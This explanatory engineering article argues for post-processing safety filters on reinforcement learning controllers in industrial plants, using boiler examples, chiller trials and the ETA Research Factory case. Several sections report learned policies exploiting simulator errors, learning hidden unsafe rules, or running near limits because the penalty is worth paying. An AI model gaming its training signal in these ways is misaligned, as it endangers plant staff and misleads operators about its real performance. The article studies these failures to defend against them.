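# Why reinforcement learning policies need post-processing before deployment on industrial sites

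## Learned policies, plant control systems and what post-processing means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, largely by trial and error. On an industrial site, a policy might decide which chillers run, when a boiler fires or how much coolant flows to a reactor. Software or hardware usually checks each action before it reaches the equipment and changes it where necessary. This step is post-processing, and the component that performs it is the enforcement layer. The case for having an enforcement layer depends on how engineers train the policy and what already controls the plant.

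### How engineers train a policy

A policy maps the plant's measured state to an action. Control engineers have long called such a rule a feedback controller, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably. Under a policy, each action depends on the state the plant has reached, whereas a timetable fixes the actions in advance.

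A real plant makes the other terms concrete. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The state was a list of 50 sensor values, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were on, and the system recorded it every five minutes. The action was a list of 12 values. Some were setpoints, meaning targets that other controllers then hold, and some switched equipment on or off. The reward, a number that scores each step, was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time:

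return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Summing rewards over time matters because an action's effects outlast the step in which it happens. For example, chilling extra water now uses energy but may save more in the afternoon. Luo and colleagues dropped the discount factor and averaged energy use over a fixed period ahead, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand. Their learned system used about 9% less energy than Trane's own rule-based controllers at one site and 13% less at the other.

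Trial and error on a live plant is slow, and the early errors can be expensive or dangerous, so most training happens elsewhere, often in a simulator. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, describes a policy that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified thermal model of a real building and then ran in that building for a two-month cooling season. The policy held indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

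A policy can also perform worse on a real site than in simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports on a site with combined heat and power units, which produce heat and electricity together. During 90 simulated days, the policy ran the site at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the existing rules. During three days on the real site, the policy averaged 8.6 cents and the rules 8.3. Three days is a small sample, but the researchers concluded that the simulator's results did not fully carry over, even though they had calibrated it. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance the simulation-to-reality gap.

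The alternative is to learn from logged data, the plant's own records of what its existing controller did and what followed. Luo and colleagues did this, collecting about 10,000 examples in a month of operation and retraining every day on all the data so far. Logs describe the real plant, which a simulator may not, but they contain little information about actions the old controller never took. Neither approach comes with a guarantee. In a table comparing families of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without an explicit model of the plant, as "none intrinsic".

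### A boiler and a tank

In a simple invented example, a boiler heats a tank of water that must stay between 45 and 85 °C. The tank gains 6 °C an hour with the boiler on and loses 4 °C an hour with it off. The boiler must run for 3 hours once started and stay off for 2 hours once stopped.

A policy decides once an hour whether the boiler should be on or off. Its reward is the negative of that hour's energy cost, at a price set by the time of day. The full state consists of the tank's temperature, whether the boiler is on, how long it has been on or off, and the time of day. A tank at 60 °C rises to 66 °C after an hour with the boiler on, or falls to 56 °C with it off.

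The example contains two kinds of limit. The run and rest times are action constraints. They restrict the command itself, so a clock is enough to check them before anything goes to the boiler. The temperature range is a state constraint, because it restricts what the tank does after the command is sent, which can't be measured in advance. Luo and colleagues divide the limits on their chiller plants in the same way. Their policy could guarantee the limits on actions, but the limits on later sensor readings needed a prediction model. Predicting the invented tank's temperature takes one addition, but in a real tank the temperature also depends on how much hot water people draw.

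### The control system already in place

The lowest level of a plant's control system consists of sensors, which measure things, and actuators such as valves, switches and motors, which move things. A controller reads the sensor, compares the reading with a setpoint and sends a correction to the actuator, according to the 2023 guide to securing industrial control systems from NIST, the US standards institute. This circuit is called a control loop.

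The standard controller at this level is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If e is the gap between setpoint and reading, its output is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that has persisted and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Each term has a constant, called a gain, that an engineer tunes. PID loops and simple switching logic commonly run on a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. At a refinery or power station, a distributed control system links many such controllers under a supervisory level, which chooses the setpoints and on/off states that the loops below carry out. According to NIST, these loops' cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

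HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, classifies the protections that sit alongside the control system by what they do. An alarm alerts an operator to something that needs attention. A trip detects that the plant has crossed a set point near its safe limits and returns it to a safe state. It should not normally reset itself. An interlock blocks a control action, from a person or a program, that could start a hazard, and releases once the condition clears. Many engineers call both trips and interlocks "interlocks".

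Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically add a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators built to a rated reliability. The system brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls does not disable it.

Operators watch all this on screens, adjust setpoints and answer alarms, but they are a fallible last defence. In its guidance, HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

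A learned policy usually operates at the supervisory level, as it did in the chiller trials and in the month-long house test described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025). In the house, the policy sent an indoor temperature setpoint to the heat pump manufacturer's own controller, which continued to run the machine. This arrangement leaves the fast, proven control loops unchanged, but the equipment may not do what the policy chose. The researchers advise leaving out records of such mismatches when a policy keeps learning on site.

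Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), a trade article, describes an even more cautious arrangement, in which the policy only adjusts a PID controller's gains. According to the article, letting a learned policy control actuators directly is rarely acceptable in safety-critical plants.

One exception is DIII-D, an American experimental fusion machine, where a learned controller set the power of the particle beams that heat the plasma every 50 milliseconds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes this as full machine-learning control, but hard-coded limits on the actuators still applied. Despite the volume of research, field experience of any kind is scarce. The review of heating and cooling control cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11% of the studies they examined had applied reinforcement learning in a real building.

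### Post-processing

Post-processing is any step that checks or changes the policy's action after the policy has produced it and before the equipment receives it. As a formula,

a′ = F(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the policy's action and a′ is the action that reaches the equipment. F may return a unchanged, replace it with a permitted action close to it, or reject it and hand over to a fallback controller, the conventional controller that ran the plant before. An enforcement layer that passes safe actions unchanged and alters only the others is a safety filter.

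Suppose the hypothetical boiler started an hour ago, the energy price has just jumped and the policy outputs "off". F returns "on" because two hours of the minimum run remain. Because F doesn't change the policy itself, the policy may output "off" again an hour later if the price stays high, and F will again return "on". The s in the formula can also include more than the policy's inputs. F needs the boiler's running time even if the policy was trained without it.

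The boundary between policy and post-processing is partly a matter of definition. At each step, the program that Luo and colleagues built sampled 100,000 candidate actions that met the action constraints, dropped those it predicted would break a state constraint, and normally picked the best of the rest based on predicted energy use and the uncertainty of that prediction. This screening is part of the policy because it happened before the program chose an action. Post-processing in the strict sense came afterward, when the building management system ran its own safety checks on the chosen action and could modify it before passing it to the equipment.

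Engineers have other ways of getting a policy to respect limits. The simplest is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the size of the violation, whenever the simulated plant breaks a limit. The penalty applies only during training, so if the finished policy outputs a forbidden action, the penalty can't keep it from reaching the boiler. λ is also hard to choose. Luo and colleagues knew that small violations were tolerable but found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values.

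Constrained training keeps the limit separate from the reward, and the algorithm maximises return subject to a cap on violations, usually on their expected amount. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, consider a cap on the expected amount typically insufficient for engineering systems. Even with a stricter cap, someone would still have to decide whether to check the policy's output before sending it to the equipment.

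A robotics paper, *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), adds a practical argument for enforcing safety limits outside the policy. Strict limits during training can restrict exploration and slow learning, and the policy adapts poorly to safety requirements added after installation. The researchers instead put what they call a "post-processing safety filter" around a finished policy, whose limits they can change without retraining.

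Approval before installation is another kind of check, which judges the policy as a whole. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy a policy on a continuous industrial process. It is designed to control the probability of a "false go", the approval of a policy that should not have been deployed. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) combines approval with post-processing for data centres. The system moves each unsafe action into the permitted set, and operators test candidate policies in a digital twin, a simulator built to match the facility, before any of them goes live. Approval can keep a bad policy off the site, but it can't correct a bad command from a policy that passed.

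### Reliability and safety

An enforcement layer can protect reliability and safety, which people often confuse. *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson's 2011 book on system safety, defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule every day while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

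In a column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson points out that an accident can result from the way components interact even when every component works exactly as specified. Similarly, the enforcement layer F can apply its rules perfectly, and the tank can still overheat if nobody wrote a rule to prevent it.

An emergency stop shows how safety and reliability can conflict. If a fault in the invented boiler's controls forces a shutdown with the tank at 60 °C, the danger of overheating is gone, but the hot water supply may become less reliable. The tank cools by 4 °C an hour and falls below 45 °C in under four hours unless someone restarts the boiler, which the rest rule forbids for the first two hours. Continuing to run the boiler with a doubtful temperature sensor would favour reliability over safety.

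On some plants, an unnecessary stop is also bad for safety, because the plant then has to go through a risky restart. The *Safety Digest* on startups and shutdowns from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times as often during startup as during normal operation. In 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia and killed two people while the unit was restarting after a long outage that included a control system upgrade. The CSB found that staff had not tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart and that operators had too little training on the new controls.

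Stopping a process safely may require keeping some equipment running. HSE notes that some processes stay safe only through continued action, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that slows the reaction. Cutting the power is a sensible default for a boiler that is overheating its tank, but on a reactor that depends on an electric cooling pump, it would stop the pump that keeps the reactor safe.

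## Equipment limits missing from the training model

A training simulator predicts the plant's next state from its current state and the policy's action. Engineers keep simulators simple, partly because training takes many steps. In *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*, Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for an offshore gas platform on about 600,000 simulated steps, which took 78 minutes. With a simulator ten times slower, training would have taken about 13 hours, and engineers often train many policies before they keep one. Equipment limits are easy to leave out of a simple model because its equations for heat and flow work without them.

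### What simulators leave out

Every actuator has a limited range. If a policy requests more flow than a pump can deliver, the pump runs at its maximum and the plant ends up in a state that the simulator didn't predict. A policy can also request too little. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues trained drone controllers in a simulator that did not fully capture the drone's dynamics (*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The real drone needed a baseline thrust of roughly 30% to counter gravity and fly stably, so they had to add a reward for minimum thrust.

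A sudden jump in one setpoint can also do harm by disturbing everything downstream. Torraca Neto and colleagues let their policy change pressure and flow setpoints only in bounded increments, but this didn't keep the compressors within their temperature limits. In simulation, the policy exceeded those limits 80–90% more often than a predictive controller with the same choice of actions. The researchers attributed this to treating the temperature limits as penalties in the reward.

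Equipment takes time to move, and forcing it to move faster can damage it. Closing a valve too quickly can send a pressure surge down the pipe, and heating thick metal too quickly can crack it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) lists the valves' physical response time among the differences between its simulation and a real building. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, modelled a chiller with equations that assume it has already settled into a steady state. The equations followed the trend of a real chiller's power use but do not cover start-up. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that each start of heating or cooling equipment uses significantly more power than steady running. Training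 on the steady-state equations alone would not penalize a policy for that extra power.

Minimum run and rest times protect machines that wear mainly when they start and stop. If the simulator omits these limits, a policy can learn to switch a machine on for single hours when heat is cheap. On the real site, either the local controller overrides the early shutdown command, or the machine stops and wears out sooner.

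Dead time is the delay between a command and its first measurable effect, and slow communication adds to it. Suppose readings from the example tank arrive half an hour late while the boiler heats the tank by 6 °C an hour. When the policy's input is 83 °C, the tank is already at 86 °C, one degree over its limit. Delay can also keep a policy from learning good control. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action* (2025), a policy controlled a motor that turned a cylinder to suppress vibration caused by passing flow. The policy kept to slow commands, and the researchers suspected that a delay in the motor's response was the reason. After they added past motor commands to the policy's state, it learned faster commands that suppressed the vibration better.

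Friction can also make a valve stick, so that the stem stays in place through small changes in the command and then jumps. A policy trained only on a valve that moves exactly to its commanded position may request 41% and then 42% with no effect, and at 43% the valve jumps and the flow overshoots its target. The valve sticks again during the correction, so the flow can keep swinging around the target.

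Other limits, such as motor temperature, depend on what the equipment has been doing for the last few minutes or months. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a four-legged robot carrying 3 kg walked for only 7 minutes before a knee motor overheated, because its training had ignored motor temperature. With a policy trained to account for motor temperature, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. In *Olaf* (2025), a paper about a robot version of an animated character, a neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds and the researchers stopped the test. With temperature in the reward, the motor averaged 77 °C in the final minute of a test, just under its 80 °C threshold, but the robot moved slightly less accurately. Both examples are robots and each comparison rests on very few runs, but they are still good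 evidence that better training can remove a problem when engineers know the limit and can simulate it.

Equipment wear is slower and harder to price. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) warns that rapid switching may bring minimal short-term gains while shortening the life of valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. A reward calculated from the energy bill omits this wear because the bill doesn't include the cost of a valve failing two years early.

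Some limits are missing because the engineers who build the simulator don't know them. A manufacturer's local controller may contain timers, start-up sequences and protective rules. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* reports that details of this logic are often unavailable. A policy might switch on a heat pump and get no heat for several minutes because of a start-up sequence that the simulator lacks.

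Even an accurate model goes out of date as boilers lose efficiency, owners add components, sensors drift and chillers foul. Sensor drift and chiller fouling both affected the Google and Trane sites. Each change may require engineers to revise the simulator and retrain the policy. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that a policy may also not work at a similar plant next door, because small differences in the available measurements can be enough to make it fail.

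A real site may lack some of the measurements a policy was trained on. In the underfloor heating project, some sensor readings that the simulation had supplied did not exist in the real building, so the researchers had to retrain the policies without them. The simulation also gave the policy sole control of the heating, whereas people in the building could change the settings too.

### How training exploits a flawed model

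An omission would matter less if it raised every policy's predicted return by the same amount. The ranking of policies would stay correct, and training would still pick the best one. In practice, the error differs from policy to policy. If J(π) is the return that policy π would earn on the real plant, the simulator predicts

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Training searches for the highest Ĵ. A policy can reach the top because it is good, so that J is high, or because the simulator flatters it, so that e is high. The more policies the search compares, the likelier it is that the winner owes part of its score to the error.

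Suppose the boiler's simulator omits the three-hour minimum run. One policy runs the boiler in blocks of three hours or more, and the simulator correctly predicts a cost of €20 a day. Another runs it for single hours when heat is cheap, at a predicted cost of €16 a day. On the real boiler, the local controller stretches each one-hour run to three hours, which extends it into expensive hours and raises the second policy's cost to €23. The second policy therefore looks €4 a day cheaper in simulation but costs €3 a day more in practice. The omission can also cause the tank to exceed its temperature limit. A one-hour run that starts at 70 °C should end at 76 °C, but after three hours the tank is at 88 °C.

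*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) puts the general point strongly: the learning algorithm "will inevitably discover and *exploit* the tiniest inaccuracies in the simulator's physics". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this a precise form. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) but J(π′) > J(π)

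as with the two boiler policies. The paper proves that such a pair nearly always exists when policies can vary continuously, as the probabilities in a policy's choice of action can. The exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and trivial cases in which every policy scores the same. The reasoning is geometric. If some small adjustment to a policy raises its simulated return and lowers its real one, then the policies before and after the adjustment are an exploiting pair. If there is no such adjustment anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. The result still holds if the comparison is restricted to policies that are close to the best.

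This proves only that a misranked pair exists. Training may not land on it, and the loss may be tiny. The paper therefore also asks when a model can't misrank two policies by more than some tolerance ε in both directions. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference, in any state and for any action, between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next. The guarantee holds as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, is no longer than

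H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ at 0.01 and ε at 1, H is 11 steps, which is less than half a day for a boiler with hourly decisions. A policy that acts every three minutes and plans a day ahead has a horizon of 480 steps. Even if its designer tolerates a misranking worth a tenth of the maximum return, δ must be below about 0.0002. This is a worst-case bound, proved for finite numbers of states and actions, so a particular plant may do much better. The bound still explains why a model that is accurate from one step to the next can predict a whole day of operation poorly.

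A policy that improves on the old controller has to act differently from it, which can lead to conditions where the plant's logs contain little data and model error is likely to be largest. *From Data to Valves* (2026) reports this problem in a system for controlling heating and cooling valves. The simulator's representation of cause and effect was fragile and varied from unit to unit, and a policy trained from scratch drifted away from the recorded data. Every remedy that worked pulled the policy back to that data, which the paper describes as "exactly where a simulator is unnecessary".

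A policy can also learn unsafe behaviour that no simulated test will expose. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a policy on a simplified cooling loop with two legs, each with four heaters. The reward counted the heaters that were on and subtracted a penalty for overheating. When the researchers approximated the policy with a decision tree, they found that it would turn on every heater if one leg were much hotter than the other. The simulated physics never allowed such a difference, so the behaviour never reduced the reward, and the researchers argue that it is probably not a concern. Their argument depends on the simulated physics being accurate. A fault that the model omits could produce the temperature difference on a real loop, and the policy would then add heat.

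Researchers can reduce the problem during training. Montana and colleagues trained a policy on temperature readings that were off by up to 1 °C. After an initial transient, the policy kept the loop below its limit with errors of 4 °C, though not with much larger ones. The policy-aware method trains the simulator against an adversary that searches for policies whose real and simulated returns differ most. Both approaches help with errors that someone can generate or measure, but those caused by an undocumented timer in a boiler may not be among them.

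### Jerky and all-or-nothing commands

Policies often push actuators to their extremes or switch them back and forth rapidly. Control engineers call the all-or-nothing version bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain it with a standard result from the mathematics of optimal control. Suppose an action a between −1 and 1 affects the plant in proportion to its size, and the reward is a score for the state minus a cost c(a) for acting. The best action at each moment then maximises

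k·a − c(a)

where k is the value, in future reward, of pushing the plant one unit in the positive direction. If acting is free, this is a straight line in a, and a straight line is highest at one end. The best action is therefore 1 when k is positive and −1 when it is negative, however small k is. If the cost is |a|, the best action is one of the extremes or zero. If the cost is a², the best action is k/2 up to the limits, which changes smoothly with k.

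A simulator that omits wear makes all-or-nothing control optimal in many problems. To test how far this explains the behavior of trained policies, Seyde and colleagues restricted several learning algorithms to the two extremes of their continuous action range. On most of the simulated robot tasks, the restricted policies did about as well as unrestricted ones. Policies that were free to choose intermediate actions often chose the extremes anyway. A penalty on actions reduced this tendency but also discouraged the exploration that training needs.

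Bang-bang commands can appear even when they are not optimal. Mysore and colleagues built a toy problem in which the ideal action was equal to the distance from the target. The learned policies behaved more like a switch, constantly overshooting and correcting. The researchers suspect that a policy that learns to oscillate early in training gets stuck in that behavior.

They also measured current draw in test flights. Their drone averaged 8.07 amps under a conventional PID controller and 22.87 amps under Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller that followed the pilot's commands about equally well. Neuroflight's designers had already tuned its reward to encourage smooth commands, but its policies still sent the motors commands that oscillated so rapidly that the motors could overheat or the drone could become unflyable.

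Mysore and colleagues' remedy was to change what training maximises, from the expected return J to

J − λ₁·‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ₂·‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

The first penalty grows when successive actions differ. The second grows when the policy gives different actions for sₜ and for a slightly altered copy of it, s̄ₜ, which makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise. Ten policies trained this way drew 4.86 amps on average, less than the PID controller. They followed commands less accurately, with an average error of 9.3 degrees per second against 5.0, which the researchers considered acceptable for flight. The electrical current was measured on one small drone, so the ratio may be very different for a pump or a chiller, but rapid commands can waste power and heat motors in those machines too.

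For buildings, the evidence is from simulation. Ahmed and colleagues penalised the jerk of the commands, meaning how quickly their acceleration changes, in a two-zone model fitted to building data. This cut equipment switching by 60%. On standard benchmark tasks, the same penalty made commands much smoother, but the score fell by 31% on one walking task and rose by 13% on a landing task. Some switching brings no benefit. In *TARC* (2025), the policy also chose how often to act. On a real toy-sized car it did as well as a policy that acted at a constant high frequency, and on a four-legged robot it did better with less than half as many commands.

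The obvious alternative is to smooth the commands after the policy has produced them, which is a simple form of post-processing. Mysore and colleagues advise caution. A filter changes how the plant responds, and a policy trained without it may overcompensate. In their toy problem, two common filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) had a better experience with a skid-steer loader, a compact construction machine that its policies tip up and balance. One controller could run on the real machine without a filter, but its behaviour could be improved with

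a′ₜ = β·a′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·aₜ

which mixes each new command with the previous filtered one. Whether a filter helps evidently depends on the policy and the machine, so engineers have to test the two together.

### The ETA Research Factory

The site with combined heat and power units, where the simulated savings disappeared, was the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. This case is useful because the researchers knew about several of the limits above and built them into the system.

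The policy ran the factory's high-temperature heating network, which has two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a storage tank. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the producers and consumers of heat and has no controls. During production, the network should supply heat at 70 °C, and the middle of the buffer must stay between 45 and 85 °C. Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three settings for each of the four controllable components. The heat and power units and the boiler could be off or run at one of two fixed temperatures, and the storage tank could charge, discharge or stand idle.

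The enforcement layer had two parts. The first was a mask that removed actions that would have stopped a heat and power unit before it had run for three hours, a limit based on the manufacturer's minimum average run time. The second switched control to the site's ordinary rules whenever the buffer temperature left its range, until it returned. The local controllers continued to operate the pumps and valves throughout.

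The researchers also modelled the local control logic as well as the physics in their simulator, and calibrated it with measurements from the site. Over a two-day check, its total electricity figure was off by 6% and its gas figure by 5%. But several calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggested errors in the model or the measurements. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues found larger errors in a separate 24-hour check of a model of the factory's heating network, with electricity 13.3% too low and gas 11.6% too low.

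The policy and the existing rules performed as follows over 90 simulated days and 3 days on the real network:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Run time, as a measure of wear (hours; longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
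| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the policy did better than the rules on cost, supply temperature and efficiency, but on the real network it did worse on all three, and its temperature shortfall was three times theirs. It kept only its small advantage in emissions.

The temperature figures are consistent with the policy having exploited errors in the simulator. The simulator correctly predicted the rules' shortfall of 1.1 K, but its prediction of the policy's shortfall was off by a factor of nearly four. Training had selected the policy for its score in that simulator, whereas the rules came from engineers' experience. Exploitation doesn't explain every error, since the simulator also underestimated the rules' energy efficiency by five percentage points. The study doesn't identify which omission from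 the simulator caused the discrepancies.

Besides the problems caused by model error, the policy never used the second heat and power unit and kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, both in simulation and on site. It therefore took little advantage of changing electricity prices, although doing so is the main reason to have controllable storage. The researchers blame the reward weights, a discount factor that undervalued later savings, and the lack of forecasts in the policy's inputs. The constant switching also shows that an enforcement layer protects only what its rules cover. The mask covered the heat and power units, but no equivalent rule held the tank in one mode.

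The researchers trained the policy on seven-day periods to cover a full week of factory demand, but they tested it on site for only three days. The real runs also started from different tank temperatures because nobody could reset the network between them, which makes the total rewards hard to compare. Costs and emissions per kilowatt-hour are less sensitive to the starting temperatures. The tests covered only one network, at a research site where demand could be controlled for the experiment, and a commercial factory could be harder.

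The trial was part of a larger benchmark on the same network. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains the benchmark's data, which include simulated and real runs of the learned policy, model predictive control and a market-based controller. Model predictive control also relies on a model of the plant, so comparing its simulated and real results could help separate the effects of a poor model from those of a poor policy.

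The policy ran stably on the real network, with the mask and the fallback in place to prevent short runs and extreme temperatures. Neither could restore the savings or the supply temperature. A supply at 66.5 °C is 3.5 K below its target but well within the range of 45 to 85 °C, so the fallback does not trigger. A stricter limit near 70 °C would have kept the water hotter, mainly by having the old rules control the system for more of the day.

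## Why training and testing cannot guarantee a safety limit

A perfect simulator would remove the errors that training exploits, but training would still maximise an average, and a safety limit has to hold every time. For the example tank, the requirement is

45 ≤ Tₜ ≤ 85 °C for every hour t

One hour at 95 °C violates the safety limit. A thousand hours at 60 °C afterwards bring the average back to about 60 °C, but they don't undo the violation.

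Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, where a limit holds on average, from hard safety, where it holds at every time step. They also separate safety during training, while the policy is still exploring, from safety in deployment. In their view, process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety for policies that have finished training. Simulators largely address safety during training, but a policy that keeps learning on site, like the one for the chillers, is still training while deployed.

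### The price of a violation

A penalty in the reward puts a price on breaking the limit, and the best policy pays the price whenever it is worth paying. Suppose that running a plant close to a temperature limit saves €10 an hour and carries a 0.1% chance each hour of exceeding the limit, for which the reward deducts €5,000. The expected penalty is

0.001 × €5,000 = €5 an hour

so running close to the limit is worth €5 an hour on balance, and a perfectly trained policy will do it all the time. In a year of 8,760 hours, it saves €87,600, breaks the limit about nine times and incurs €43,800 in penalties. Training has worked correctly here. The reward simply describes a different problem from the one the plant's owner has.

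A penalty above €10,000 would reverse the decision. But with any finite penalty P, a risk below 10/P an hour is still worth taking. With a penalty of €1 million, the policy takes risks of up to 1 in 100,000 an hour. To make it avoid a risk of 1 in 100 million, the penalty would have to exceed €1 billion. Penalties of that size also make learning erratic, because a single simulated violation outweighs the savings from millions of ordinary hours.

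A larger penalty helps only if the violation occurs during training. The chance that 1,000 simulated hours close to the limit contain no violation is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the event never occurs in training, the penalty never enters the reward, whether it is €5,000 or €5 billion, and running close to the limit appears to raise profit at no risk. A month of plant logs would have a 0.49 probability of not containing the event. Simulators can run for much longer. The gas platform policy trained on about 600,000 steps, enough to meet a one-in-a-thousand event hundreds of times, but probably not enough to meet a one-in-a-million event even once. Engineers can start simulated runs in dangerous states or make faults artificially common, but only for faults they have thought of.

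### A cap on the average

Constrained training replaces the price with a cap. Its standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c for violations and a cap κ on their expected total:

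maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ κ

Here E is the average over all possible runs. In the tank example, c could be 1 for each hour the tank is above 85 °C and 0 otherwise. A plant with several limits has a cost and a cap for each.

Many algorithms solve this through its Lagrangian, which combines the two lines into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0

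The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. It improves the policy with λ held fixed, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. It then raises λ if the policy exceeds the cap, or lowers λ, though never below zero, if the policy is under it. The algorithm therefore finds the size of the penalty λ, and the engineers only have to decide how many violations they can tolerate.

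The result still only limits the average rate of violations. If, for the plant that saves €10 an hour near its limit, we replace the €5,000 penalty with a cap of 0.0005 violations an hour on average, the best policy uses the full cap. It runs close to the limit half the time, saves €5 an hour on average and breaks the limit about four times a year. λ settles at €10,000, where the expected penalty for running close to the limit equals the saving.

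Averages also don't show how severe each violation is. An average cap of 0.1 hours a day above 85 °C allows one hour every ten days, or ten hours in a row every hundred days. Discounting weakens the constraint further, because with γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps into a run counts only 37% as much as an immediate one.

Setting the cap to zero gives hard safety only in theory. Since c is never negative, an average of zero means no violations. But the algorithm estimates J_C from a finite number of simulated runs, so it can't distinguish a violation rate of zero from one too low to have shown up. And if a disturbance can push the plant over the limit whatever the policy does, no policy meets the cap.

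### Constrained policies in simulated plants

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) had a stronger aim in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, which was to keep an entire batch within its limits with a chosen probability. They trained neural networks to predict, for each action, the worst violation that would occur later in the batch. The policy chose the most rewarding action whose predicted worst violation, plus a safety margin, stayed below zero. They then simulated 1,000 batches at a time and adjusted the margin until the desired share stayed within the limits.

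This was tested on two simulated processes. In one, cyanobacteria produce a food pigment, and in the other, a reactor must stay below 420 K for safety and must not overfill. The tests also included model predictive control, which used the average values of the uncertain model parameters.

| Process | Controller | Batches that broke a limit | Product (each process in its own units) |
|---|---|---|---|
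| Pigment | Policy without margin | 82% | 0.169 |
| Pigment | Policy with margin | 1% | 0.166 |
| Pigment | Model predictive control | 53% | 0.168 |
| Reactor | Policy without margin | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor | Policy with margin | 9% | 532 |
| Reactor | Model predictive control | 66% | 714 |

The predictive controller's results show that if the average batch just touches the limit, roughly half of all batches exceed it. Adding margins greatly reduced violations, with almost no loss of product in the pigment process but a 22% loss in the reactor. The researchers had aimed for violation rates of 1% and 10%, so the method worked as intended. Still, about one in eleven four-hour reactor batches exceeded the temperature limit, even in the simulator they had used to set the margin.

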